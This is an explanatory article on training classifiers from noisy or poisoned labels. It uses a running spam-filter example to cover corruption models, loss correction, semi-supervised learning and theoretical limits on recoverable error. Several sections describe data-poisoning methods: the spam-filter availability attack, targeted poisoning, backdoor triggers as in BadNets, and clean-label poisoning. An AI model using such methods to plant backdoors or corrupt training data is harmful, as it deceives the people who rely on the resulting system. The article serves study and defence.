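# Learning from unreliable or partly poisoned datasets: what semi-supervised methods can and cannot recover

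## What does it mean for training data to be unreliable or poisoned?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, classifies each email as "spam" or "legitimate". To build a classifier, engineers usually collect examples, each an input paired with a label that gives its category. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that fits the examples. Some of the labels are usually wrong because people make mistakes, many cases are unclear, and data is collected and processed inconsistently, as *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) notes. When a filter learns from material that outsiders send in, some of those outsiders also have a reason to tamper with that material.

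Suppose that the staff of a company have labelled 10,000 emails. In truth 6,000 are legitimate and 4,000 are spam, and 500 of the labels are wrong. The company wants a filter for the mail that has yet to arrive. The uncorrupted source of that mail, together with its correct labels, is the clean distribution, and the share of emails from it that a filter gets wrong is the filter's clean error. Nobody can compute the clean error directly. A learner can only count mistakes on the sample. For a rule h and m examples, each an input x with a label y,

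sample error of h = (number of examples where h(x) ≠ y) / m

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing a candidate rule with the lowest sample error. This makes sense when the sample is large and correctly labelled, because a rule's sample error is then close to its clean error. When some labels are wrong, sample error measures only how often a rule disagrees with the given labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey chapter for a Springer volume whose preprint predates peer review, uses a separate term for this quantity, the disagreement rate.

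In the email example, a perfect filter disagrees with 500 of the labels, so it has a 5% error rate on them. A filter that reproduces every mistake the staff made has an error rate of zero, so empirical risk minimisation selects it if it is among the candidates. With neural networks it often is, because most of them have enough parameters to memorise their training data, as Carlini (2021) points out in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*.

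### Five hundred wrong labels

The harm from the 500 errors depends on which emails they affect. A software fault, for example, could flip each label with probability 5%, whatever the email contains. About 300 legitimate emails would then be labelled "spam" and about 200 spam messages would be labelled "legitimate". In any large group of emails with similar content (invoices, holiday offers, mail in Portuguese), roughly one label in twenty would be wrong, so correct labels would outnumber errors in every such group.

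Suppose instead that the staff are careless. They label obvious spam and personal letters correctly but mislabel some marketing newsletters, which a recipient may or may not have signed up for. If the set holds 1,250 newsletters and the staff get 40% of them wrong, there are again 500 errors, all in newsletters. If it holds only 625, the same 500 errors affect 80% of the newsletters. Most newsletter labels are then wrong, and a learner that follows the majority learns the mistake.

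In the last version, a fraudster gets into the labelling tool and changes 500 labels. The set contains 400 spam messages that imitate a certain bank. The fraudster marks all 400 as legitimate and uses the other 100 changes on similar messages. All of the filter's evidence about these messages now indicates that they are harmless.

An auditor who rechecked 200 randomly chosen emails would expect to find about ten errors in each version. The 5% error rate is accurate in every version, so it can't be used to tell the three problems apart.

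### A ladder of corruption models

Researchers describe such situations with corruption models, which specify how bad examples get into the data. The table orders the main models by how much freedom they give whoever or whatever corrupts the data. The noise rate, η, is the probability that a training example is open to corruption.

| Model | What selects the examples | What may change | In the 10,000 emails |
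|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Chance, at one rate for all | The label flips | Every label has a 5% risk |
| Class-conditional noise | Chance, at a rate that depends on the true class | The label flips | One spam message in eight passes as legitimate, with no errors the other way |
| Instance-dependent noise | Chance, at a rate that varies with the input | The label flips | 40% of newsletters, nothing else |
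| Malicious label noise | Chance, at rate η | An adversary picks the label | About 500 random emails reach the attacker, who relabels any of them |
| Malicious noise | Chance, at rate η | An adversary picks both input and label | About 500 random places hold whatever the attacker writes |
| Poisoning | The adversary, within a fixed budget | Inputs, labels or both | The attacker chooses which 500 examples to add or alter |

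Types of label noise go by different names. Random label noise is called "random classification noise" in learning theory, where Angluin and Laird introduced it in 1988, and "symmetric noise" in much work on deep learning. Diochnos calls malicious label noise "malicious classification noise".

Class-conditional noise tends to come from confusion between similar categories, as when crowd workers sort images. Instance-dependent noise comes from inputs that are hard to label or of poor quality, and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses medical images as the standard case. Models of random and class-conditional noise both assume that all examples of one class are equally likely to be mislabeled, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) explains. This assumption makes proofs easier but is probably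 false for most real data. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) developed a statistical test of it in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* and concluded that the noise in a real-world dataset is unlikely to be class-conditional.

Most models also limit how often labels can be wrong. Massart noise, a common form of instance-dependent noise, keeps the flip probability below one half at every input. This allows the newsletters with 40% errors but not those with 80%. Models of class-conditional noise usually require the two classes' flip rates to add up to less than one, so one of the rates may exceed one half.

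Whether a label is wrong can depend as much on who assigned it as on what the email contained. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) gives each labeller a separate pattern of errors and treats ordinary instance-dependent noise as the special case with a single labeller. Suppose ten employees label 1,000 emails each, and one of them decides every label by tossing a coin, which produces about 500 errors. If the company assigned the emails at random and the learner has no record of who labelled each one, these errors amount to plain random label noise. But if the coin-tosser received all the Portuguese emails, the labels on those emails carry no information.

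The lower half of the table covers corruption by an adversary. Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by who picks the examples and whether the adversary has a budget. Under noise, a random mechanism determines which examples the adversary can corrupt as the data is generated. The adversary may corrupt those examples but cannot choose them, and has no set number to corrupt. Under poisoning, the adversary knows from the start how many examples it can corrupt and chooses which ones.

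How many of the 400 messages that imitate the bank end up mislabelled depends on the type of corruption. Under malicious label noise with η = 0.05, the attacker can change the labels of about 20 of them, selected at random, and the other 380 or so keep their correct labels. Under malicious noise, the attacker can replace all of the roughly 500 randomly selected messages in the dataset with new imitations marked "legitimate", which then outnumber the 380 or so that are correctly labelled. A poisoner who can choose which labels to alter can relabel all 400 and have 100 changes left.

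But more freedom to choose the errors does not always mean more damage. Careless staff with an average error rate of 5% can still mislabel 40% of the newsletters, while malicious label noise at the same rate affects only about 5% of them, however clever the attacker.

Usage of the word "poisoning" also varies. In "nasty noise", an older model from learning theory, an adversary can see the whole dataset and replace a limited number of examples of its choice, so Diochnos counts it as poisoning despite its name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), uses the word more broadly, for adversarial attacks during training, including tampering with the model itself.

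### What an attacker may want

Attackers also differ in their aims. Both NIST and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sort attacks by three of them.

An attacker may want to make a spam filter so bad that the company switches it off. Nelson and colleagues showed how this could be done by adding spam emails that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail to a filter's training data, which made the filter block more legitimate messages. According to Carlini, changing 1% of the training set reduced the filter's accuracy to chance. This is called an availability or indiscriminate attack, and it is easy to notice if someone monitors accuracy.

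An attacker may instead want a single mistake, such as letting through a particular fake invoice addressed to a particular finance director. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) stresses that such targeted attacks are harder to notice because they hardly affect general performance. On a test of 10,000 emails, one additional mistake raises the error rate by 0.01 percentage points.

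A backdoor is a planted rule that the attacker can use repeatedly. For example, an email filter with a backdoor might accept as legitimate any email with a certain string of characters, called the trigger, in its footer, and handle all other mail normally. In BadNets, which NIST lists as the first attack of this kind, Gu and colleagues (2017) added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned images with the patch to that class. Ordinary mail does not contain the trigger, so a filter with a backdoor can have a very low clean error. Clean error is a good measure of the damage from noise and sabotage, but a poor way to detect a single chosen mistake or a backdoor.

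Whatever the attacker's aim, a person who looks at a crudely mislabelled example can see the error. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by planting only examples whose labels a human checker would accept. The attack is realistic when the attacker supplies the inputs and someone else labels them. NIST's example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software then labels it.

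### Learning from emails without labels

Labelling emails takes staff time, but unlabelled emails accumulate by themselves, so suppose the company has another 490,000 that nobody has labelled. Semi-supervised learning trains on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) gives the typical labelled share as 1 to 10% of the data; here it is 2%. Modern methods learn from the other 98% using two ideas, often in combination.

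A pseudo-label is a label that the model guesses for an unlabelled example and then trains on. The model first learns from the labelled emails, then outputs probabilities of "spam" and "legitimate" for each unlabelled email. If the larger probability reaches a threshold, the email joins the training data with that category as its label. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) used a threshold of 0.95 in most of its image classification experiments. At that threshold, an email with a spam probability of 0.97 is labelled spam, while one at 0.80 stays out unless the model becomes more confident. Training continues on the enlarged set, and the guesses change as the model changes.

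This assumes that confident guesses are mostly right. It also assumes, as *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) explains, that inputs form dense clusters separated by sparse regions, and that the members of a cluster share a class. Pseudo-labels are themselves a source of label noise, which is rarely random. A model that has learned to classify one kind of email badly will mislabel that kind repeatedly, and Diochnos observes that its error rate on such a part of the data can exceed one half.

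The other idea is consistency: small changes to an input should not change the output. The algorithm takes an unlabelled email, makes two slightly different versions of it, and adds a penalty to the training objective for any gap between the two predictions. In its simplest form the penalty is

‖p(u′) − p(u″)‖²

where u′ and u″ are the two versions of the email and p is the list of probabilities that the model outputs. No label enters the formula. As Ouali and colleagues explain, the penalty pushes the boundary between the classes out of crowded regions and into sparse ones, since a boundary through a crowd would give different answers for near-identical inputs. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) still describes consistency methods as the dominant family.

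Sohn and colleagues combine the two ideas. The model guesses a label for a lightly altered image, perhaps mirrored or shifted by up to an eighth of its width or height, and the guess counts only if the model's confidence is above the threshold. Training then pushes the model to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy of the image.

Consistency training assumes that a small change to an input leaves its true class unchanged, which is not obvious for email. A phishing message may copy a genuine bank notice word for word except for one link. The two texts are nearly identical but have opposite labels, and a method that smooths over small differences will tend to give them the same label. *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) warns that when its assumptions fail, semi-supervised learning may not improve accuracy and may even lower it. The methods normally also assume that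 labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same source. In practice, people check unlabelled data less closely, which saves labour but, as Carlini argues, makes attacks easier.

### What might make up for bad labels

If 80% of the labels on the 625 newsletters are wrong, the labels alone still fit two explanations equally well: newsletters are mostly legitimate and the staff mislabeled them, or newsletters are mostly spam and the staff were right. A learner needs other information to choose between them, and three kinds may help.

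Unlabelled emails show how emails group together without relying on anyone's judgement of them. Several methods that Ouali and colleagues mention create more unlabelled examples by discarding suspect labels and keeping the emails.

A trusted set is a small set of examples known to come from the clean distribution with correct labels. The company might pay an expert to label 200 newly arrived emails. If newsletters are as common among these emails as in the training data, the set will contain about a dozen. That is enough to cast doubt on the staff's labels for newsletters, but too few to train a filter on.

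Structure in the data is an assumption about how inputs relate to one another, such as the clusters above. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) uses a property called expansion, which means that sets of inputs have many neighbours outside themselves, so correct labels can spread to nearby inputs. Newsletters could receive correct labels this way if they shade gradually into other legitimate mail, but not if they have no close neighbours in the rest of the mail.

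## When does random label noise average out?

Suppose that a software fault produces random label noise at a rate η below one half. Any filter h chosen without looking at the labels can disagree with a label in two ways:

- The label is correct and h is wrong, with probability (1 − η) × (clean error of h).
- The label is wrong and h is right, with probability η × (1 − clean error of h).

If both are wrong, they agree, because there are only two categories. Multiplying the probabilities is valid because the fault hits the emails that h gets right as often as those it gets wrong. Adding the two cases gives

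expected disagreement of h = η + (1 − 2η) × (clean error of h)

Expected disagreement with the noisy labels increases linearly with clean error whenever η is below one half, so ranking the filters by either measure gives the same order. Diochnos, who credits the result to Angluin and Laird, notes that it holds even if no filter is perfect.

At a noise rate of η = 0.4, a filter with a clean error of 5% disagrees with 41% of the labels on average, and one with a clean error of 10% disagrees with 42%. The better filter still ranks first, but the gap between them shrinks from five percentage points to one. Chance fluctuations in a measured rate fall with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap one fifth as wide takes about 25 times as much data. In general the factor is 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.2 at 5% noise and 2,500 at 49%.

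### How many examples are enough?

A learner has a finite sample and many candidate rules, and a bad rule may look good by luck. Angluin and Laird's theorem gives a sample size that makes this unlikely. It applies to a finite set of candidates, H, that includes a perfect rule. The learner needs an upper bound η_b on the noise rate, itself below one half. If the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²)

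then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that minimises disagreements has a clean error below ε.

The proof starts from the identity, which implies that a perfect rule has an expected disagreement of η, while a bad rule, one with a clean error of ε or more, has at least η + ε(1 − 2η). With m examples, the learner can measure every candidate's disagreement to within half of that gap. The perfect rule's measured disagreement is then below the midpoint and every bad rule's is above it, so no bad rule can have the fewest disagreements. The logarithm appears in m because the measurements must be accurate for all the candidates at once.

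For a million candidate rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 17,300 examples if η_b is 0.05 and about 350,000 if it is 0.4. Laird later replaced ε² with ε, so far fewer examples are needed when ε is small. For infinite sets of rules, a term based on the VC dimension replaces the logarithm. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way.

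A company rarely has a value for η_b, but it can estimate one from the noisy data. The perfect rule disagrees with a share η of the labels on average, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates is close to η in a large sample. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with a guess of 1/4 for η_b, then moves to 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to one half each time. In each round it draws a larger fresh sample and finds the lowest disagreement rate. It stops once this rate is below the current guess by a safety margin, which starts at 1/8 and also halves each round.

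If η is 0.4, the procedure will very probably reject 1/4 and 3/8 and stop at 7/16 or 15/32. Diochnos proves that, when the procedure succeeds, 1 − 2η_b is at least a quarter of 1 − 2η. Using the estimate instead of the true rate therefore multiplies the theorem's sample size by at most 16.

This all requires a perfect rule to be among the candidates. Otherwise the lowest disagreement rate reflects both the noise and the best rule's own errors. A minimum of 14% could come from a perfect filter under 14% noise, or from a filter with a 10% error rate on clean labels under 5% noise. The minimum is still an upper bound on η, though perhaps a loose one.

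### Different flip rates for different classes

Under class-conditional noise, two rates replace η. Let a be the probability that a spam message carries the label "legitimate", and b the probability that a legitimate email carries the label "spam". A noise matrix lists the chance of each label given the true class:

| True class | Label "legitimate" | Label "spam" |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1 − b | b |
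| Spam | a | 1 − a |

If p(x) is the true probability that email x is spam, the probability that its label reads "spam" is

q(x) = b + (1 − a − b) × p(x)

The rates must add up to less than one because of the factor in brackets. If a + b = 1, q(x) is the same for every email and the labels contain no information. If the sum is greater than one, emails that are more likely to be spam are less likely to be labelled "spam".

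Suppose that 60% of spam is mislabeled as legitimate and no legitimate email is mislabeled as spam, so the error rates add up to 0.6. Then q(x) = 0.4 × p(x), which never reaches 0.5, so a filter that follows the majority label lets everything through. But q still ranks the emails in the same order as p, so lowering the threshold on q from 0.5 to 0.2 restores the correct decisions.

Loss correction achieves the same thing during training. A loss is the penalty for a prediction, given a label. In forward correction, the model estimates p(x), the matrix converts this into an estimate of q(x), and the result is compared with the noisy labels. Backward correction uses the inverse of the matrix to change the penalties so that their average over the label noise equals the penalty under the correct label.

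In the version of the 10,000 emails where one spam message in eight is labelled "legitimate", backward correction changes the penalties for emails labelled "spam". If the loss counts errors, the penalty becomes 8/7 for passing such an email and −1/7 for blocking it. Emails labelled "legitimate" keep the usual penalties of 1 for blocking and 0 for passing. A filter that lets everything through gets a total penalty of 3,500 × 8/7 = 4,000 from the 3,500 emails labelled "spam", which equals its true number of errors. A perfect filter blocks all the spam, so the 500 mislabelled messages add 500 to its total, the other 3,500 subtract 500, and the total is 0.

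A filter that has memorised the labels agrees with every one, so it gets all the deductions for agreement and none of the penalties for disagreement. Its corrected loss is −500, which is lower than a perfect filter's. The corrected loss is right on average for a rule chosen independently of the labels, so a network that can memorise its training data still needs something else to keep it from doing so.

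### Estimating the matrix from noisy data

Loss correction requires the matrix, but more than one matrix may fit the noisy data. Suppose q(x) never exceeds 0.875, even for the emails that look most like spam. The labellers may be missing one spam message in eight, or the labels may all be correct and one in eight of those emails may be legitimate. More labels of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

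*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) shows how to estimate both flip rates, with accuracy that improves as data accumulates, if most labels are correct on average and the classes are mutually irreducible. Mutual irreducibility means that neither class's inputs are a mixture that contains a share of the other's. In practice, some emails must be almost certainly spam and others almost certainly legitimate. This assumption is hard to defend where every spam message closely imitates genuine mail. One implementation was accurate on three datasets, including the nuclear particle data that motivated the work, while another still needed development.

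Repeated labels offer another way. Suppose several employees label each email independently, with the same flip rates a and b. The share of spam is a third unknown. Two labels per email provide only two independent figures (how often both are "spam" and how often they differ), so different combinations of the three unknowns can fit equally well. For example, 40% spam with a = 12.5% and b = 0 produces the same pairs of labels as 38% spam with a = 10.2% and b = 1.4%.

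A third label per email distinguishes the two cases, because all three labels are "spam" for 26.8% of emails in the first case and 27.5% in the second. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a general proof that at least three informative noisy labels are needed to identify the matrix, and that three are enough. The labels alone don't determine which class is which, but the condition a + b < 1 does.

*Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) applies the same theorem to items with several tags, where noisy labels for other tags can replace repeated labels for the same tag. In both cases, the labels must be independent once the true class is fixed, which isn't true when three employees all misread the same newsletters.

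Some methods try to find the individual errors instead. Liu, Jin and Han (2026), in *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling*, train classifiers on many random subsets of the data and, for each example, average the cross-validation errors of the subsets that contain it. A mislabelled example makes its subsets slightly noisier, which should raise its average. In a simulation with 800 correct and 200 wrong labels, the average noise levels for the two groups differed by only about 0.0015, and the simulation used two million subsets to separate them. It also used the true noise levels, whereas the method uses cross-validation error as a substitute. The theory assumes that correct and incorrect labels fall on the same mix of inputs, so it does not cover errors concentrated in one kind of input, such as newsletters.

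### Errors that gather in one region

When the flip probability depends on the input, the ranking can change. In the earlier example, the staff mislabelled 40% of the 1,250 newsletters and made no other errors. Filter A gets 1,000 newsletters wrong and everything else right, a clean error of 10%. Filter B gets 300 other emails wrong, a clean error of 3%. On average, A's predictions differ from 700 labels and B's from 800. A looks better because each of its mistakes has a 40% chance of matching a wrong label, while none of B's mistakes match one.

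A perfect filter still beats both, with 500 disagreements. This is true under Massart noise in general, where the flip probability η(x) has a limit η below one half. Writing OPT for the average flip probability, the identity becomes

expected disagreement of h = OPT + average of [(1 − 2η(x)) if h is wrong on x, otherwise 0]

Every mistake costs at least 1 − 2η on average, so a rule whose disagreement is close to OPT must have a low clean error. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, state the sample size needed to get within ε of OPT. It is proportional to

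d × log(1/ε) / ((1 − 2η)² ε)

where d is the VC dimension. Statistically, then, Massart noise averages out too, provided that a perfect rule is among the candidates. (Sloan proved a similar result for malicious label noise.) The result does not cover the 625 newsletters with 80% wrong labels: if they are all legitimate, a filter that blocks every one has only 125 disagreements, against 500 for a perfect filter.

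Tsybakov noise lies between these cases. Flip probabilities may come arbitrarily close to one half, but only on a small share of inputs. For every t between 0 and 1/2,

share of inputs with η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t is at most A × t^(α/(1 − α))

where A and α are constants. With A = 1 and α = 1/2, at most 10% of emails may have a flip probability of 0.4 or more, and at most 1% may have one of 0.49 or more. The model suits data in which labellers struggle with borderline cases. According to Nasser and Tiegel, the number of examples needed to learn a linear rule grows roughly as 1/ε^(2 − α). A smaller α allows more near-random labels and demands more data.

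### Rules that the data determine but a computer can't find

These sample sizes assume that a learner can search all the candidates, which may be impractical for rules such as parities. A parity rule picks some positions in a string of bits and outputs whether the number of ones there is odd or even. For 100-bit strings there are 2¹⁰⁰ parities. With η_b = ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Angluin and Laird's formula gives about 23,000 examples, but checking every parity against them would take more than 10³⁰ comparisons. With correct labels, a learner can find the rule quickly by solving a system of linear equations. Diochnos reports that learning parities efficiently from noisy labels is a central open problem, and that several cryptographic systems depend on it being hard.

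Minimising disagreements can be hard even for simple rules. A monotone conjunction outputs "yes" only if all the features on a list are present. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the conjunction with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that worked on every dataset would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method. Their proof turns a network into a dataset, so that a conjunction with at most k disagreements exists exactly when some set of k nodes touches every link.

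However, the datasets in that proof are artificial, and the hardness of minimising disagreements does not make conjunctions unlearnable. Under random label noise, a learner can check each feature separately. It estimates from a large sample how often the feature is missing from inputs whose correct answer is "yes", and drops the feature from the conjunction if this happens too often. Diochnos describes this as an efficient way to learn conjunctions without minimising disagreements.

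The same approach extends to statistical-query algorithms, which use only estimated averages over the data, never individual examples. Random label noise changes these averages in a predictable way, so a learner can undo the change. Most known learning algorithms can run on such averages, and the standard exception is learning parities. Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) explain in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that this correction fails for Massart noise because the learner cannot tell how much noise affects each input.

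The test case is the halfspace, a rule that adds up weighted features and answers "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Since the 1990s, efficient algorithms have learned halfspaces under random label noise to any desired accuracy. Under Massart noise, nobody knew an efficient algorithm that guaranteed even 49% error with flip probabilities of at most 1%, until *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) provided one. For any distribution of inputs and any bound η below one half on the flip probabilities, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of features, the number of bits per example and 1/ε. With high probability, it outputs a rule that disagrees with at most a fraction η + ε of the noisy labels.

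The algorithm first fits a halfspace by minimising a loss. Each disagreement adds to the loss in proportion to the input's distance from the boundary, and each agreement subtracts a smaller amount, also in proportion to distance. At an input x, the expected loss is

(disagreement rate at x − λ) × (distance of x from the boundary)

with λ set close to η. The resulting halfspace may be poor overall, but beyond some distance from its boundary it disagrees with at most η + ε of the labels. The algorithm keeps its predictions there, removes those inputs and starts again on the rest. The output is a list of halfspaces, each with its own region. The paper also proves that fitting a single halfspace with a convex loss, the usual shortcut, can fail to beat guessing by any useful margin.

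The paper guarantees that the learned rule disagrees with the noisy labels on at most a share η + ε of inputs. The labels may themselves be wrong on another share η, so the paper's bound on error against the true halfspace is 2η + ε. This bound is strong at 1% noise but worthless at η = 0.4, where 2η is 80%.

A disagreement rate of 41% can therefore correspond to very different clean errors. Under random label noise at η = 0.4, the clean error is 5%. In the newsletter example, η is also 0.4, but only 5% of all labels are wrong, so a filter that disagrees with 41% of them has a clean error of at least 36%. If all the newsletters are legitimate, simply letting every email through gives 45% disagreement.

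Later work suggests that efficient algorithms can't do much better without further assumptions. Diakonikolas and Kane proved that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant fraction of η, even if OPT is far smaller. Nasser and Tiegel raised this lower bound to η. Their result holds even if every flip probability is either 0 or η and the vast majority of inputs have no noise, as with the newsletters. They also showed that under Tsybakov noise these algorithms can't guarantee accuracy appreciably better than a coin toss.

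These proofs left open whether an algorithm that uses individual examples could do better. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) largely ruled this out. It showed that any polynomial-time learner with error below a certain constant fraction of η would also solve "learning with errors", a problem about noisy linear equations that cryptographers believe is hard. The result depends on that belief and concerns worst-case inputs, so a particular set of emails may be much easier to learn from.

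Recent work has mostly reduced the amount of data needed to reach an error of η + ε. These results assume a margin, meaning that no input lies within a distance γ of the true boundary. The method in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) needs about 1/(εγ)² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and outputs a single halfspace. An earlier method needed about 1/(γ⁴ε³), according to *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025). With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, these formulas give 40,000 and 80 million examples.

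Getting close to OPT efficiently requires assumptions about the inputs. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) studies well-behaved input distributions, for which polynomial-time algorithms exist. Real emails may not follow such a distribution, and the guarantee no longer holds if they don't. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) therefore adds a test. If the inputs are Gaussian and the labels satisfy the Massart condition, the algorithm accepts the data with probability at least 2/3. Whenever it accepts, its error is close to the best possible with high probability. However, the number of samples it needs grows faster than any polynomial as the required accuracy increases, and the exponent rises steeply as η approaches one half.

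## How much malicious data makes a clean classifier unrecoverable?

Every result so far concerned wrong labels on genuine inputs. Under malicious noise the attacker also writes the inputs, and this sets a much lower limit on the corruption that a learner can survive. Kearns and Li proved in 1988 that no learner can guarantee a clean error below ε once the malicious noise rate η reaches

ε / (1 + ε)

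For a target error of 5% the limit is about 4.8%. Neither a larger sample nor a faster computer changes it.

### Two truths, one dataset

The proof in Diochnos needs only two inputs. Suppose that 95% of the company's mail is copies of one routine invoice and the other 5% is copies of one bank notice. Two candidate filters both pass the invoice, but filter A passes the bank notice and filter B blocks it. One filter is perfect, and the learner must work out which.

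Wherever chance gives the attacker a place in the dataset, the attacker writes a bank notice with the wrong label. The dataset then contains three kinds of example:

| Example | Probability | Expected number in 10,000 at η = 4.76% |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice, labelled "legitimate" | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | 9,048 |
| Bank notice, correct label | (1 − η)ε | 476 |
| Bank notice, wrong label | η | 476 |

The last two rows are equal when (1 − η)ε = η, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε). If filter A is perfect, the 476 correct labels are "legitimate" and the 476 planted ones are "spam". If filter B is perfect, the labels are reversed, so the learner sees an even split either way.

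A learner that picks A with probability 95% when A is perfect must therefore also pick A with probability 95% when B is perfect. The wrong filter misclassifies every bank notice, so its error on clean mail is 5%. More data of the same kind would have the same even split of labels. Clean unlabelled emails would show that bank notices make up 5% of real mail, not 9.5%, but they wouldn't show which label is right. One bank notice with a trustworthy label would be enough to identify the right label.

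An attacker with a higher noise rate can do the same by corrupting just as many examples as needed and leaving the rest clean. The argument requires only that two candidate rules agree on one input and disagree on another, as two conjunctions do when they are identical except for one extra feature.

Below the limit, empirical risk minimisation works, and the reason takes only a few lines. The perfect rule disagrees with planted examples only, so with at most a share η of the data. The selected rule has no more disagreements than that. Even if all of them fall on clean examples, which make up a share 1 − η of the data, its error on the clean examples is at most

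η / (1 − η)

In a large sample this is close to its clean error. The bound equals ε when η = ε/(1 + ε), so the two results match. The bound on clean error is 5.3% at a noise rate of 5%, 25% at a rate of 20%, and 50% at a rate of one third, which is no better than random guessing.

The number of examples a learner needs grows quickly as the noise rate approaches ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the target error rate. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples when the noise rate is Δ below that limit, where d is the VC dimension. If ε is 5% and Δ is 0.5 percentage points, the two terms are 2,000 and 200d, before constant factors. If Δ shrinks to 0.05 percentage points, they grow to 200,000 and 2,000d.

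### Who chooses which examples to corrupt

Malicious label noise is far less harmful. The adversary can relabel randomly drawn examples but can't write new ones, and a learner can tolerate any noise rate below one half. Sloan's proof compares this adversary with random label noise, which flips every randomly selected label at rate η. Given the same opportunities, the adversary can differ from random noise only by leaving some of those labels correct. Each label left correct removes one disagreement between the data and the perfect rule, and at most one between the data and any bad rule, so the perfect rule's advantage never shrinks. The sample size from Angluin and Laird's theorem is therefore still sufficient.

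Label poisoning also changes only labels, but a budget slightly above ε/2 is enough to push the error to ε. Suppose a clean set of 10,000 emails includes 500 bank notices, and a poisoner flips the labels on 251 of them. If the candidates include a filter that is wrong on every bank notice and right about everything else, it disagrees with only the 249 unflipped labels on the notices, the fewest of any candidate, so empirical risk minimisation selects it. The poisoner has altered 2.51% of the data and caused a clean error of 5%.

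In Diochnos's example, the inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and every candidate rule gives the same answer to all strings with the same number of ones. When the strings are long, each such group is a small share of the inputs; at 10,000 bits, the largest holds about 0.8%. The attacker can therefore pick groups whose combined share is just over ε and flip just over half of the labels in each. Every rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is then wrong on all of the chosen groups, provided the sample is large enough to include them.

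The poisoner needs about half as many examples as the malicious attacker because changing a label removes a correct vote and adds a wrong one. Under malicious noise, the attacker can add wrong labels but can't remove correct ones, so each genuine bank notice needs a planted one to cancel it. A poisoner who may only add emails has the same limit and must plant 501 notices, or 4.8% of the enlarged set, to outvote the 500 genuine ones.

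Malicious label noise at a rate of 40% would let the attacker relabel about 4,000 of the 10,000 emails, but only about 200 of the 500 bank notices, so most bank notices would still have correct labels. What a learner can recover therefore depends more on whether the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt than on the share of bad data.

### Nasty noise

Under nasty noise, the attacker chooses both which examples to corrupt and what to replace them with. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) models an attacker who sees the whole clean sample and knows the correct rule, the input distribution and the learning algorithm. The number of examples the attacker may replace follows a binomial distribution with rate η, so in a large sample it is close to a fraction η of the examples.

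No learner that outputs a fixed rule can guarantee an error below 2η, and empirical risk minimisation gets arbitrarily close to 2η for any set of rules with a finite VC dimension. The proof of the lower bound again uses two candidate rules that differ on a single input, but here that input makes up a share 2η of the mail. At η = 5%, that is 1,000 bank notices in 10,000 emails. The attacker relabels 500 of them, which splits the labels evenly whichever rule is correct. This attack changes only labels, so the bound also applies to label poisoning.

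Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, looked at how the two models compare for learners with limited computing time. When a learner must cope with any input distribution, the difference is modest. An efficient method that reaches error τ under malicious noise can be converted into an efficient method that reaches about

τ(1 − η) + η

under nasty noise at the same rate. The formula has a simple reading. By deleting a share η of the clean examples, the attacker hides some of the mail from the learner. The rest looks like malicious noise on the mail that remains, where the learner's error is τ. In the worst case the learner gets all of the hidden mail wrong, which adds η. With τ = η/(1 − η), the total is 2η.

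This argument fails if the method relies on one known input distribution, because the remaining mail no longer follows it. The gap between the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise can then be arbitrarily large. For any ratio r, an efficient method can learn some set of rules under malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient method reaches even 51% accuracy on the same set under nasty noise at rate η/r. This result assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist.

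The efficient method in that result uses pairs of examples that have the same input but opposite labels. The attacker must have written at least one example in each pair, so the pair reveals something about the attack. Blanc and colleagues show that for methods that ignore such pairs, the tolerable rates of nasty and malicious noise differ by at most a factor of about two.

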